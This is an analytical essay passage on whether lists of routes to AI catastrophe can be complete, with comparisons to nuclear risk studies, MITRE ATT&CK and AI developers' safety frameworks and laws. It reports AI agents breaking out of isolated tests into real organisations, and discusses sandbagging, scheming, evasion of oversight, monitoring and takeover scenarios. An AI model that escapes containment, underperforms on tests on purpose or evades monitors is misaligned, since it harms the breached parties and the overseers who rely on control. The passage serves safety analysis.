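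Grace uses chess ratings to answer the possible objection that humans are too similar in ability for such comparisons to reveal much. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, while the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random is, by rough guesses, 400 to 2,800 points. She accepts that the total amount of AI labour matters, since systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could.

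Chess players can measure how far skill makes up for missing resources by having the stronger player start without some pieces. Versions of the chess program Leela designed to play without a queen beat many amateurs in fast games, although a grandmaster with time to think should still win. Skill cannot replace all the pieces, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. Nobody knows how far skill at planning could make up for missing resources against a government with laboratories, police and an army.

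According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares think a contest with a superintelligence would be hopelessly one-sided, like cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. But the modern army wins largely because it already has modern weapons. If its soldiers arrived with only their knowledge, they would first have to persuade somebody to build them a factory. Kraus adds that defenders could have billions of capable AI agents of their own by the time a superintelligence appears, and the programmer Vitalik Buterin has made a related argument in response to the scenario *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side.

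### Why named scenarios do not settle the dispute

If a sceptic asks for a route to catastrophe and somebody names one, the sceptic can propose a way to block it. The other side then says that a smarter system would use a different route. This exchange can repeat indefinitely without either side learning much.

Nielsen's 2023 essay gives three reasons why it is so hard to make a decisive case for or against extinction by AI:

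- The most convincing argument would be a detailed, workable route, but publishing one would create the danger. He thinks people should be glad that the published scenarios are vague.
- A strong enough argument would lead people to act, and their actions might prevent the disaster that it predicted.
- Any route that a human can describe in detail does not require superhuman intelligence, so it can't show what such intelligence would add.

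These obstacles would exist whether or not the danger was real. The lack of a convincing scenario is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it isn't evidence of danger. In his later essay, Nielsen compares the debate to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions from different simple models. Scientists didn't begin to develop satisfactory models until the 1950s and 1960s.

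The unlisted-routes argument is hard to test because no possible list could count against it, whereas one workable route that avoided all the guarded inputs would refute the claim that those inputs are enough. Researchers could still test a weaker version of the unlisted-routes argument by writing down every path they know through a simulated network, letting AI systems of increasing ability attack it, and counting the successful attacks that used none of those paths. If stronger systems found no more unlisted paths than weaker ones, the argument would lose support. The British government's Zero Energy test was not designed to measure this, but its result favors the argument, since the two newest models got through by paths that the network's designers had not intended.

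Developers have also been wrong about which systems their AI agents could reach outside simulations. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. These incidents are not evidence that AI can cause mass casualties, because the agents got into computer systems and did not have to obtain a pathogen, make a weapon or do lasting damage to a power station. Developers had already listed hacking as a danger, so the incidents revealed unexpected routes to a known kind of harm.

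### Many routes and one shared step

In his 2018 book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kaj Sotala responded to the common objection that an AI catastrophe would take a long chain of unlikely events. He described several ways an AI system might become dangerously capable, gain autonomy or acquire an advantage over people. The scenarios are disjunctive, meaning that they don't all have to happen. This argument doesn't assume a superhuman planner, and it would apply even if people could list every route.

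The argument's strength depends on how independent the routes are. If twenty independent routes each have a 5 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent.

Now suppose that all twenty routes need the same scarce material, that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting it, and that each route works half the time if he does. Each route still has a 5 per cent chance on its own. But the chance that at least one succeeds can't be more than 10 per cent, because every route fails without the material.

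People who count scenarios can easily miss how much the scenarios overlap. Twenty scenarios about deceiving the same laboratory, each with a different cover story, add much less risk than twenty with no step in common. Routes that use different materials can also overlap. For instance, they may all require an AI system whose goal is to do harm, or they may all fail once defenders notice the first attempt and tighten security everywhere.

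A shared step is less useful to defenders if it is their only protection. In the example, an attacker who got the material would almost certainly succeed by some route. An unlisted route that did not need the material could also raise the overall risk. If it had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the risk would rise from 10 per cent to 14.5 per cent, and guarding the material better would not reduce that increase.

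## Why broad categories can be complete and attack plans cannot

In the example of twenty routes that share one material, somebody already knew about all twenty. In practice, a defender has to write the list and wants a reason to believe that nothing is missing. Some lists are complete by logic alone. For example, every house fire starts either in the kitchen or somewhere else. Nobody needs to know anything about fires to write that list, but "somewhere else" includes every fire its author didn't think of.

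### Five categories that cover every case

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use the same method to sort every way AI could lead to *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans, into five categories. They were answering people who hear warnings of extinction and ask, "But how?" They first ask whether the deaths were intended. If not, the case goes into the first category, unintentional omnicide. If so, its category depends on who intended them: a state, an institution such as a company, individuals, or an AI system. A case that fits several categories, such as one in which a government and an AI system both want people dead, goes into whichever comes first in that order.

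The question about intent covers every case, because there either was an intent to kill or there wasn't. The question about who had that intent is complete only if the four answers cover everyone. Critch and Tsimerman describe the individuals as a relatively small group, so a leaderless movement of a million people doesn't obviously fit any of the four. It would fit if "individuals" meant any people who aren't acting for a state or an institution.

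The result also depends on definitions. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if somebody meant to kill some people, even if nobody meant to kill nearly everyone. In one of their stories, countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and small clashes grow into a war that kills almost everybody. No government wanted that outcome, but it counts as intentional omnicide by states. Critch and Tsimerman also leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because nobody is killed. A takeover that left everyone alive would be excluded for the same reason.

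Neither question mentions weapons, the abilities of AI or the number of deaths, so the five categories would work just as well for a poisoning with one victim. The list is complete because it is so general, but this also means it doesn't identify anything to guard. For example, pathogens appear in only one of the five stories, in which a robotics company at war with governments secretly makes biological weapons. But a state, a small group or an AI system could also use a pathogen, and one could escape by accident. Controls on pathogens would therefore prevent some cases in every category, but not all the cases in any category.

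Critch and Tsimerman say that different categories call for different preventive measures, but they offer none. Their categories are still useful for checking other lists. In their story of unintentional omnicide, robots take over the economy and politics, solar panels replace farms because farming has become less profitable, and most people starve, all without anyone using a pathogen or uranium. An analyst who had listed only weapons and hacked power stations would notice that the list had nothing under "unintentional", and would have to add something or explain why nothing belonged there.

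Broad categories can also suggest general protections. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* sorts risks by seven attributes, including intent, and matches measures to them. The measures for intentional harm include checks on customers and better security for AI models, while those for unintentional harm include clearer accountability and analysis of past failures. But a general measure like checking customers leaves open which orders a DNA supplier should refuse. To identify specific measures, the paper maps the steps in example scenarios, and the maps cover only those scenarios.

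### How reactor engineers handle missing scenarios

Nuclear engineers have argued about completeness for fifty years. In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, which tried to calculate the overall risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. The study combined fault trees with event trees, which start from a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system works. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

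The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says that no regulatory report had been received more harshly than the study. One criticism was that the list of possible accidents is infinite, so any analysis must be incomplete. More work on the known accidents will never satisfy a critic who reasons this way, because he is worried about the ones nobody has thought of.

The NRC asked seven experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) agreed that no fault tree or event tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. They thought analysts should instead show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out no significant contribution to the risk, meaning one that would at least double the total.

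The reviewers disagreed about whether the study met that standard. American reactors had several hundred reactor-years of relevant experience (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If the study had missed an important kind of accident, warning signs might have appeared by then, but the only possible one was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Some reviewers concluded that any accidents the study had missed could multiply the estimated risk by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, doubted that anyone could be so confident about an estimate far below the upper limit that experience had set on the risk.

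The group also found the study's margins of error much too narrow, and doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. Those hazards were already on the list, so this dispute was about how much risk they added. A complete list can still mislead people if its risk estimates are wrong.

In January 1979 the NRC said that it no longer considered the Reactor Safety Study's figure for overall risk reliable, but that it supported wider use of the method. Its chairman sent the statement to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the electricity industry, defended the figure. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concludes that the results were probably too pessimistic, and that if they understated the risk, it was by less than a factor of four.

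Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency supply. The Reactor Safety Study had already named small leaks of coolant and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this. The study had covered this kind of accident, but regulators had not done enough about it.

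Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a way to include accidents that nobody has thought of. They define risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario in which something goes wrong (*s*), its probability (*p*) and the damage it would do (*x*). They keep probability and damage separate because multiplying them would treat a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same risk.

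Each scenario is a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. Kaplan and Garrick therefore add another category, "other", for everything not included elsewhere, which makes the list logically complete. They admit that this looks like a trick, but argue that it turns a complaint into a question people can work on: what probability should "other" have?

Experience gives analysts some evidence about how likely an unlisted accident is. They add any new kind of accident to the list once it happens, so "other" contains only accidents that have never happened. Analysts can use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, to work out how strongly this record suggests that unlisted accidents are rare. If such accidents happen at an average rate of *f* a year, the chance of *t* years without one is *e*<sup>−*ft*</sup>. If reactors have run for 300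 reactor-years and unlisted accidents happened once in 100 reactor-years, the chance of having seen none would be only 5 per cent, so the record is good evidence that they are rarer than that. If they happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance would be 97 per cent, so the record is very weak evidence against accidents that rare.

This method is hard to apply to AI. The most capable systems have a short track record, and new models can do things that older ones couldn't, so relying on past experience is like judging a reactor by the record of a different design. Attackers can also deliberately look for whatever the list has left out.

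Kaplan and Garrick also point out that a risk analysis depends on what the analyst knows. They mention a man in Los Angeles who didn't know somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to put his hand in, and the people who put the snake there would have disagreed.

They also replied to critics of nuclear power that every alternative to reactors has unforeseen dangers too, so an incomplete list of dangers is not by itself a reason to prefer one option. That is correct, but the unforeseen dangers may not be equally serious. An unforeseen accident at a wind farm, for example, is unlikely to force a whole region to evacuate.

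Nearly four decades later, Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still considered incompleteness the most prominent criticism. But he thought analysts often know how to do a more complete assessment and don't because regulations don't require it. He gave the example of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, where people did not fully understand how certain valves would operate in a damaged plant, and one reactor lost its cooling. If he is right, more effort could fill some of the gaps in lists.

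### A fault tree for a city's water

A fault tree for a simple outcome helps show which parts of a list can be complete. Suppose most of a city's taps supply no drinkable water for a week. The table breaks down the possible explanations in increasing detail.

| Branch of the tree | Possibilities | Why the list is complete, or might not be |
|---|---|---|
| What happens at a tap | No water comes out, or the water is unfit to drink | Logic: if neither is true, drinkable water is coming out |
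| Why no water comes out | Too little entered the system, it escaped on the way, or it is still in the system but isn't reaching the tap | Physics: water does not vanish |
| When the water became unfit | Before it left the treatment works, or afterwards | Logic: there is no third time |
| Why too little water entered | Drought, a power cut, broken pumps, a mistaken command and so on | Imagination: nothing guarantees that the list ends there |

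No engineer or AI system, however clever, will find a fourth explanation for a dry tap. Yudkowsky accepts limits of this kind.

The causes in the last row are different because somebody can always add another, just as they can to a list of reasons why water becomes unfit to drink. In August 2014 officials in Toledo, Ohio, told more than 400,000 people not to drink their tap water because it contained toxins from algae in Lake Erie. That year Flint, Michigan, began taking water from a river without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead from the pipes got into the water. Both cases fit the table, because Toledo's water was unfit when it left the treatment works and Flint's picked up lead afterwards. But an analyst listing causes might have forgotten algae, or considered only leaks when thinking about the pipes.

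Even the complete parts of the table depend on how the outcome is worded. If a false warning convinced everyone that their tap water was poisonous, people would stop drinking it even though it was safe. The city would in practice have lost its supply, but the tree would not include this case.

The middle of the tree is the most useful part for a defender. A city could keep a week's supply of clean water in tanks on a hill, so that it would flow to the taps without pumps. The tanks would help whenever too little water entered the system, whether the cause was a drought, a power cut or something nobody had listed. They would not help if the pipes below them burst.

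### How real catalogues grow

ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lets us compare how fast broad and detailed lists grow. ICANNWiki's *MITRE ATT&CK* explains its three levels of detail. A *tactic* is the attacker's purpose, such as stealing passwords. A *technique* is a general method of achieving it, and a *procedure* is the way somebody actually carries out the technique. In July 2020 MITRE added *sub-techniques*, which are more specific versions of a technique.

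The table gives the counts for company networks, which MITRE calls Enterprise. The 2015 figures come from ICANNWiki, and the later ones from MITRE's release notes, including *Updates* (2026), and its 2020 poster of the catalogue.

| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 (ICANNWiki) | 9 | 96 | none |
| July 2016 (MITRE) | 10 | 121 | none |
| 2020, before regrouping (MITRE) | 12 | 266 | none |
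| 2020, after regrouping (MITRE) | 12 | 156 | 272 |
| April 2022 (MITRE) | 14 | 191 | 386 |
| April 2023 (MITRE) | 14 | 196 | 411 |
| April 2026 (MITRE) | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| October 2026 (MITRE) | 15 | 227 | 479 |

Between 2015 and the regrouping in 2020, the number of tactics rose by a third, while the number of techniques nearly tripled. From then until October 2026, tactics rose by a quarter, while techniques and sub-techniques together rose by 65 per cent, from 428 to 706. MITRE added the fifteenth tactic in April 2026 by splitting an existing one, Defense Evasion, into two, rather than by discovering a new one. The October edition added techniques that involve AI, but no new tactic.

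The growth in techniques also overstates how many new methods hackers invented. MITRE's *Updates* (2017) records the addition of techniques for Mac and Linux computers. MITRE's *Updates* (2023) describes a change of scope that added financial theft and voice phishing (tricking someone over the telephone), both of which fraudsters had been doing for years.

Most of the information in the catalogue comes from public reports of attacks, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The catalogue therefore tends to follow what attackers have done, and it can lack a whole tactic for years. In 2012 hackers wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but MITRE did not add a tactic for damaging or disrupting systems until 2019. A broad list drawn from experience usually changes more slowly than a detailed one, but unlike Critch and Tsimerman's question about intent, it is not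 logically guaranteed to be complete.

MITRE also records campaigns, which are particular series of attacks and come closest to attack plans. Its list for company networks grew from 22 campaigns in April 2023 to 57 in October 2026, while the number of techniques rose by only 16 per cent. MITRE began recording campaigns only in late 2022, so some of the increase came from adding older ones. But a list of campaigns can't be complete while people are still planning new ones.

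In August 2024 Peter Slattery of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and colleagues published the AI Risk Repository, which collected 777 AI risks from 43 earlier frameworks and sorted them into seven domains and 23 subdomains. The average framework mentioned 34 per cent of the subdomains, or about eight. The most comprehensive covered about 70 per cent.

Some of the frameworks had a narrow purpose and weren't meant to cover everything. The figures are still a good reason to consult several lists, since any one list probably omits risks that others include. They don't show how complete the combined list is, because the repository could only include risks that at least one of the 43 frameworks mentioned. A 2025 update added a twenty-fourth subdomain, for risks from interactions between AI systems, but the seven domains stayed the same.

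### The level at which chokepoints sit

The more detailed a list is, the harder it is to make complete. Merging the entries in a complete list of routes produces a complete list of harm classes, but nobody can work out the routes from the harm classes alone. A list can also be complete but too broad to help prevent anything, such as one whose only entry is "something goes wrong".

More detail makes a list more useful. If defenders know only that a small group might try to kill thousands of people, they can do little beyond general police work. If they know the group would have to make a pathogen, they can control the DNA and equipment it would need. If they know the group will place an order with a certain supplier on Tuesday, the police can make an arrest, but nobody could list every such order in advance.

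A chokepoint is a step in a route to harm, so it is narrower than a harm class and broader than an attack plan. A harm class such as "engineered pandemic" is too broad to identify which supplier needs to screen its orders. An attack plan is too narrow, because the supplier has to screen every order, not just the one in the plan. From a step such as "obtain weapons-usable uranium", defenders can work out what to protect, and protecting it also guards against thieves they don't know about.

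At this level, logic can rarely make the list complete, so defenders have to rely on science and on facts about who makes what. Physics gives good reason to believe that the list of materials for a nuclear bomb is short. With viruses, logic provides a start, since an attacker must either get an existing one or make one. But laboratory controls cover only some ways of getting an existing virus, and DNA screening covers only some ways of making one.

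A defender could also add Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category here, for routes that use none of the guarded inputs. If those routes made up a quarter of the total risk, perfect controls on everything else would remove at most three quarters of the total, and less if attackers switched to the unguarded routes. People who want to guard a few inputs are in effect assuming that "other" is small for mass killing, while those who expect a better planner to find unlisted routes think it is large or will become so. A few years without a catastrophe can't show which group is right, because that record would be likely even if the risk from "other" routes were one in a hundred each year.

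## The lists that AI developers and laws use

Reactor engineers could debate for decades whether their lists were complete, but an AI company has to decide which dangers to test for before its next release. Lawmakers face a similar deadline when they define the disasters that companies must try to prevent. Companies and lawmakers have both had to write lists without knowing whether anything was missing.

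The table compares the safety policies of four developers with two American state laws and the European Union's code of practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| List | Entries | Rule for adding an entry | Changes since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo | Dropped persuasion; moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a research list; split up autonomy |
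| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026) | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Anthropic judges that an ability would call for stronger safeguards | Replaced a threshold for self-copying AI with an early-warning checkpoint (2024); added sabotage (2026) |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; AI that evades oversight | Analysts find a path to severe harm and the least ability a model would need to help cause it | Dropped autonomy as a separate entry; added evasion of oversight, then manipulation (both 2025) |
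| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Five outcomes involving cyberattacks, fraud, and chemical or biological weapons | The outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo | First published in 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Companies must search for other risks as well | Drafters removed large-scale discrimination and automated AI research from the named risks |
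| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Expert help with CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | The legislature must amend the law | Omits the "other grave harms" in a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Closely follows California's | The legislature must amend the law | Lowered the threshold from 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50 |

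### How a danger gets onto OpenAI's list

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and models' ability to act on their own. OpenAI also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophe it hadn't yet thought of. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the beta that April, reduced the tracked categories to the three in the table. OpenAI tests new models for abilities in the tracked categories and requires stronger safeguards when a model crosses a threshold.

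OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can describe how AI could cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not already cause it on the same scale or as cheaply without advanced AI. Finally, the danger must be measurable. This requirement concerns OpenAI's tests rather than the danger itself, so a danger that nobody knows how to measure stays off the main list, however serious it is.

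OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a second list, called "research categories", for dangers that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet all the criteria. One of these is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model that could sandbag without anyone noticing would also make test results for the first list's tracked categories unreliable.

Nuclear and radiological weapons are also on the second list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document about the company's legal duties, points to the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment. This is the argument for guarding physical inputs, and it means OpenAI is relying on other people to guard them. The company adds that outsiders can't fully study the danger because the relevant knowledge is classified. That is a reason for not testing, but the danger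 is just as large without a test.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A reasonable argument for this is that an influence campaign usually takes time, so a company that watches how people use its models may be able to stop one before it does much harm. The argument is weaker if an AI system needs to persuade only a few well-chosen people, as in some scenarios where it talks somebody into handing over a material.

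A year later OpenAI covered the subject again as "harmful manipulation", one of four categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with California's law and the EU code, which names manipulation as a risk that companies must assess. But OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it, and it estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three categories.

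### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the rewrite to the break-in at Hugging Face and to evidence that the Astra model might have reached the Critical cyber level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI says its tighter safety measures were not solely a response to the break-in.

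Both events involved dangers that were already on OpenAI's lists. The company had tracked cyberattacks since 2023, and "undermining safeguards" had been a research category since April 2025. But OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Nuclear regulators had made a similar mistake before Three Mile Island.

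The measures OpenAI announced fit this diagnosis. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) stresses stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Constantin reports that the new monitoring examines everything a model writes, aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds roughly 20 per cent to computing needs. Such monitoring may catch behaviour that doesn't fit any category, as long as the software classifies it as suspicious.

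When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, it was still using the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's safety news page, *Safety*, listed no replacement among the posts from 7 October to 9 November.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a different kind of rule: industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safeguards improve (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They would compare models using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other tests.

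A limit on general ability doesn't require anybody to list routes to catastrophe. Developers would not build a model too capable to monitor, whatever they feared it might do. Of all developers' plans, this proposal comes closest to answering the unlisted-routes argument. However, somebody would still have to decide how much ability is too much, and a model that predicts text only slightly better might be far better at something dangerous. People could also still misuse models below the limit. And the limit is only a proposal, which other developers would have to adopt.

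### Three other ways of writing a list

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. It treated cyberattacks as something to investigate further, and left out persuasion on the grounds that experts didn't understand it well enough. Version 3, from February 2026, has a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access to do serious sabotage.

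How much an entry protects people also depends on what the company does when a model reaches the threshold, so a list can stay the same or even grow while protecting people less. Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve developers' policies, found that the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy let the company consider weaker safeguards if a competitor had built an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. In version 3, Anthropic went further and withdrew its general promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

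Google DeepMind's list was the broadest of the twelve and the only one to include all four domains that Stelling and colleagues looked for: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also covered AI systems that reason about how to get around human oversight, but DeepMind called the thresholds for this exploratory and did not say how much of the risk it would accept.

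Meta started with disastrous outcomes and worked backwards, first to scenarios that could cause them and then to the abilities a model would need. Engineers work backwards in the same way when they draw fault trees. For example, one outcome is the fully automated takeover of a well-protected company network. The scenario describes the stages of the break-in, and the ability to look for is hacking at a professional level. If a new model has an unexpected ability, Meta's analysts can ask whether it helps bring about any of the outcomes, even if no existing entry covers it.

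That works only for outcomes on the list, and Meta's list of five did not include people losing control of an AI system. One of the five was widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which Karnofsky had left off his list. Meta also promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its scenarios. If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could argue that its own was not unique.

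Elon Musk's company xAI came closest to listing chokepoints. Its framework divided the use of AI to make a biological or chemical weapon into five steps and identified which were critical. According to Stelling and colleagues, no other developer's framework contained such a published model.

### Looking for routes that DeepMind's argument missed

In 2025 DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind claimed that every route to such harm requires two abilities. The model would have to be as good as the most skilled humans at avoiding detection (*stealth*), and it would have to understand its own circumstances, such as when people are watching it (*situational awareness*). DeepMind tested the model for these abilities, rather than listing the routes, and concluded that it lacked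 them.

If the claim is right, showing that a model lacks either ability rules out every route, including those not on a list. The argument fails if even one route needs neither ability.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues looked for such routes in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. They began with DeepMind's claim that people working under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, from which it had inferred that an AI system would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers found two cases in which people had done enormous damage without hiding anything:

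- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The losses in Britain alone came to an estimated $2 billion or more.
- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

In both cases somebody had access to an important system, and the ordinary checks failed. The reviewers also described slower routes. For instance, staff might come to rely on AI so heavily that their safety checks get worse, and a later model could exploit the weaker checks.

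The CrowdStrike case is strong evidence against the claim about human oversight. The Knight Capital case is weaker, since the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion measure of severe harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show that an AI system could carry out a long hostile plan without stealth. DeepMind could reply that its argument was only about scheming, but the reviewers point out that its main claim was much broader, that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. One action may be enough to cause severe harm, and a system doesn't need to avoid detection once the damage is done.

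DeepMind's general approach is still promising, but like RAND's conditions for extinction, it needs an argument that every route to catastrophe shares the requirement. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind supported its claim about oversight with little more than a short comparison between AI systems and employees.

### How the laws define a catastrophe

The EU code has the most open list. It names four systemic risks that companies must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also compile a list of other risks that their models could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and work out which of them are systemic. They must consider what they know about the model and similar models, and information from the authorities.

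It isn't clear how much this search achieves. OpenAI describes a process that draws on its own research, outside experts and governments, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists only the four categories that the code already names. The search may have found nothing else, or OpenAI may have left further risks out of the public document, which is only a summary for EU purposes.

California's SB 53 has a closed list of three kinds of behaviour, shown in the table. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving one of these behaviours. New York's legislature first chose a threshold of 100 people, but the RAISE Act now uses California's figures.

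The thresholds for deaths and damage are far lower than those in OpenAI's own framework, which should bring more routes within the law. But the three kinds of behaviour exclude some very serious routes. Suppose a hacker directs an AI model step by step in an attack on a waterworks, and 60 people die. The attack would appear to fall outside the definition, because the law covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. The law also requires a risk to be "foreseeable", which excludes routes that nobody could have anticipated.

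SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, had a more open definition. After naming specific harms, it added "other grave harms" of comparable severity, a category much like Kaplan and Garrick's for accidents that nobody has thought of. That made the definition more complete, but a company can't easily prove that it has guarded against a harm that nobody has described. Under SB 53, developers must publish a framework and can be liable for up to $1 million each time they violate it. Legislators who want to enforce a duty like this have a good reason to write a definite list, even if they know it is incomplete.

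### What agreement between the lists shows

The lists have partly converged. Nine of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied monitored between two and four kinds of danger, nearly always chosen from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Developers agree less on particular entries. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September. Cohere excluded nuclear weapons and self-copying AI because it considered the research on them immature.

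Agreement between lists can be evidence that they are nearly complete, and the amount of overlap can be used to estimate how much is missing. Suppose two proofreaders check the same page separately. One finds 20 mistakes and the other finds 15, including 12 that the first had found. The second caught 60 per cent of the first one's mistakes, so she probably caught about 60 per cent of all the mistakes on the page. If her 15 are 60 per cent of the total, the page has 25. The two of them found 23 different mistakes, so about two remain.

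This calculation fails if the second proofreader has seen the first one's notes, because the overlap may then come from copying. The developers have seen each other's lists. Most of them published their frameworks after making the same commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Meta and OpenAI use almost identical criteria for adding a danger. OpenAI says its approach draws on a proposal by METR and on industry practice, and it consults the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers. The EU code then made four categories compulsory for any company that signed it. Twelve similar lists are therefore much weaker evidence of completeness than twelve similar lists written independently would be.

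Copying lets companies compare results and share tests. But if one company has overlooked a danger, the others probably have too. The frameworks in MIT's AI Risk Repository, which have many different purposes, agree much less.

### Why the lists change

Some of the changes came from foresight. OpenAI listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and DeepMind added evasion of oversight more than a year before that incident. Researchers had long discussed these dangers, so the companies were adopting known ideas. So far, incidents have changed how OpenAI monitors its models more than which dangers it tracks.

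Convenience is harder to establish as a motive, because companies rarely admit to it. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Most developers also didn't explain why they had left a danger out. Requiring that a danger be measurable can serve either purpose, because it keeps a company from running meaningless tests but also removes the dangers that would be hardest to deal with. OpenAI's documents now include manipulation again, which shows that a law can make a company restore a danger it had removed, although the law can't make the company good at assessing that danger.

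No developer in the table lists a small group using AI to take over a country. The American laws cover only a single incident that causes deaths, injuries or property damage, which excludes a gradual, peaceful takeover. The EU code includes concentration of power as an example of a risk to consider, but lets each company decide whether its model poses that risk.

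## Gaining power through human institutions

Guarding pathogens and weapons materials would not stop a peaceful takeover. People usually gain power by getting jobs, winning votes, signing contracts, spending money and giving orders that others obey. An AI system, or a small group using one, might gain power in the same ways. This is the main challenge to a short list of physical inputs, because computing power is the only input on the list that every such takeover needs.

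### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, going on strike or boycotting companies. They also influence them without trying, because businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over most human work, both kinds of influence would weaken.

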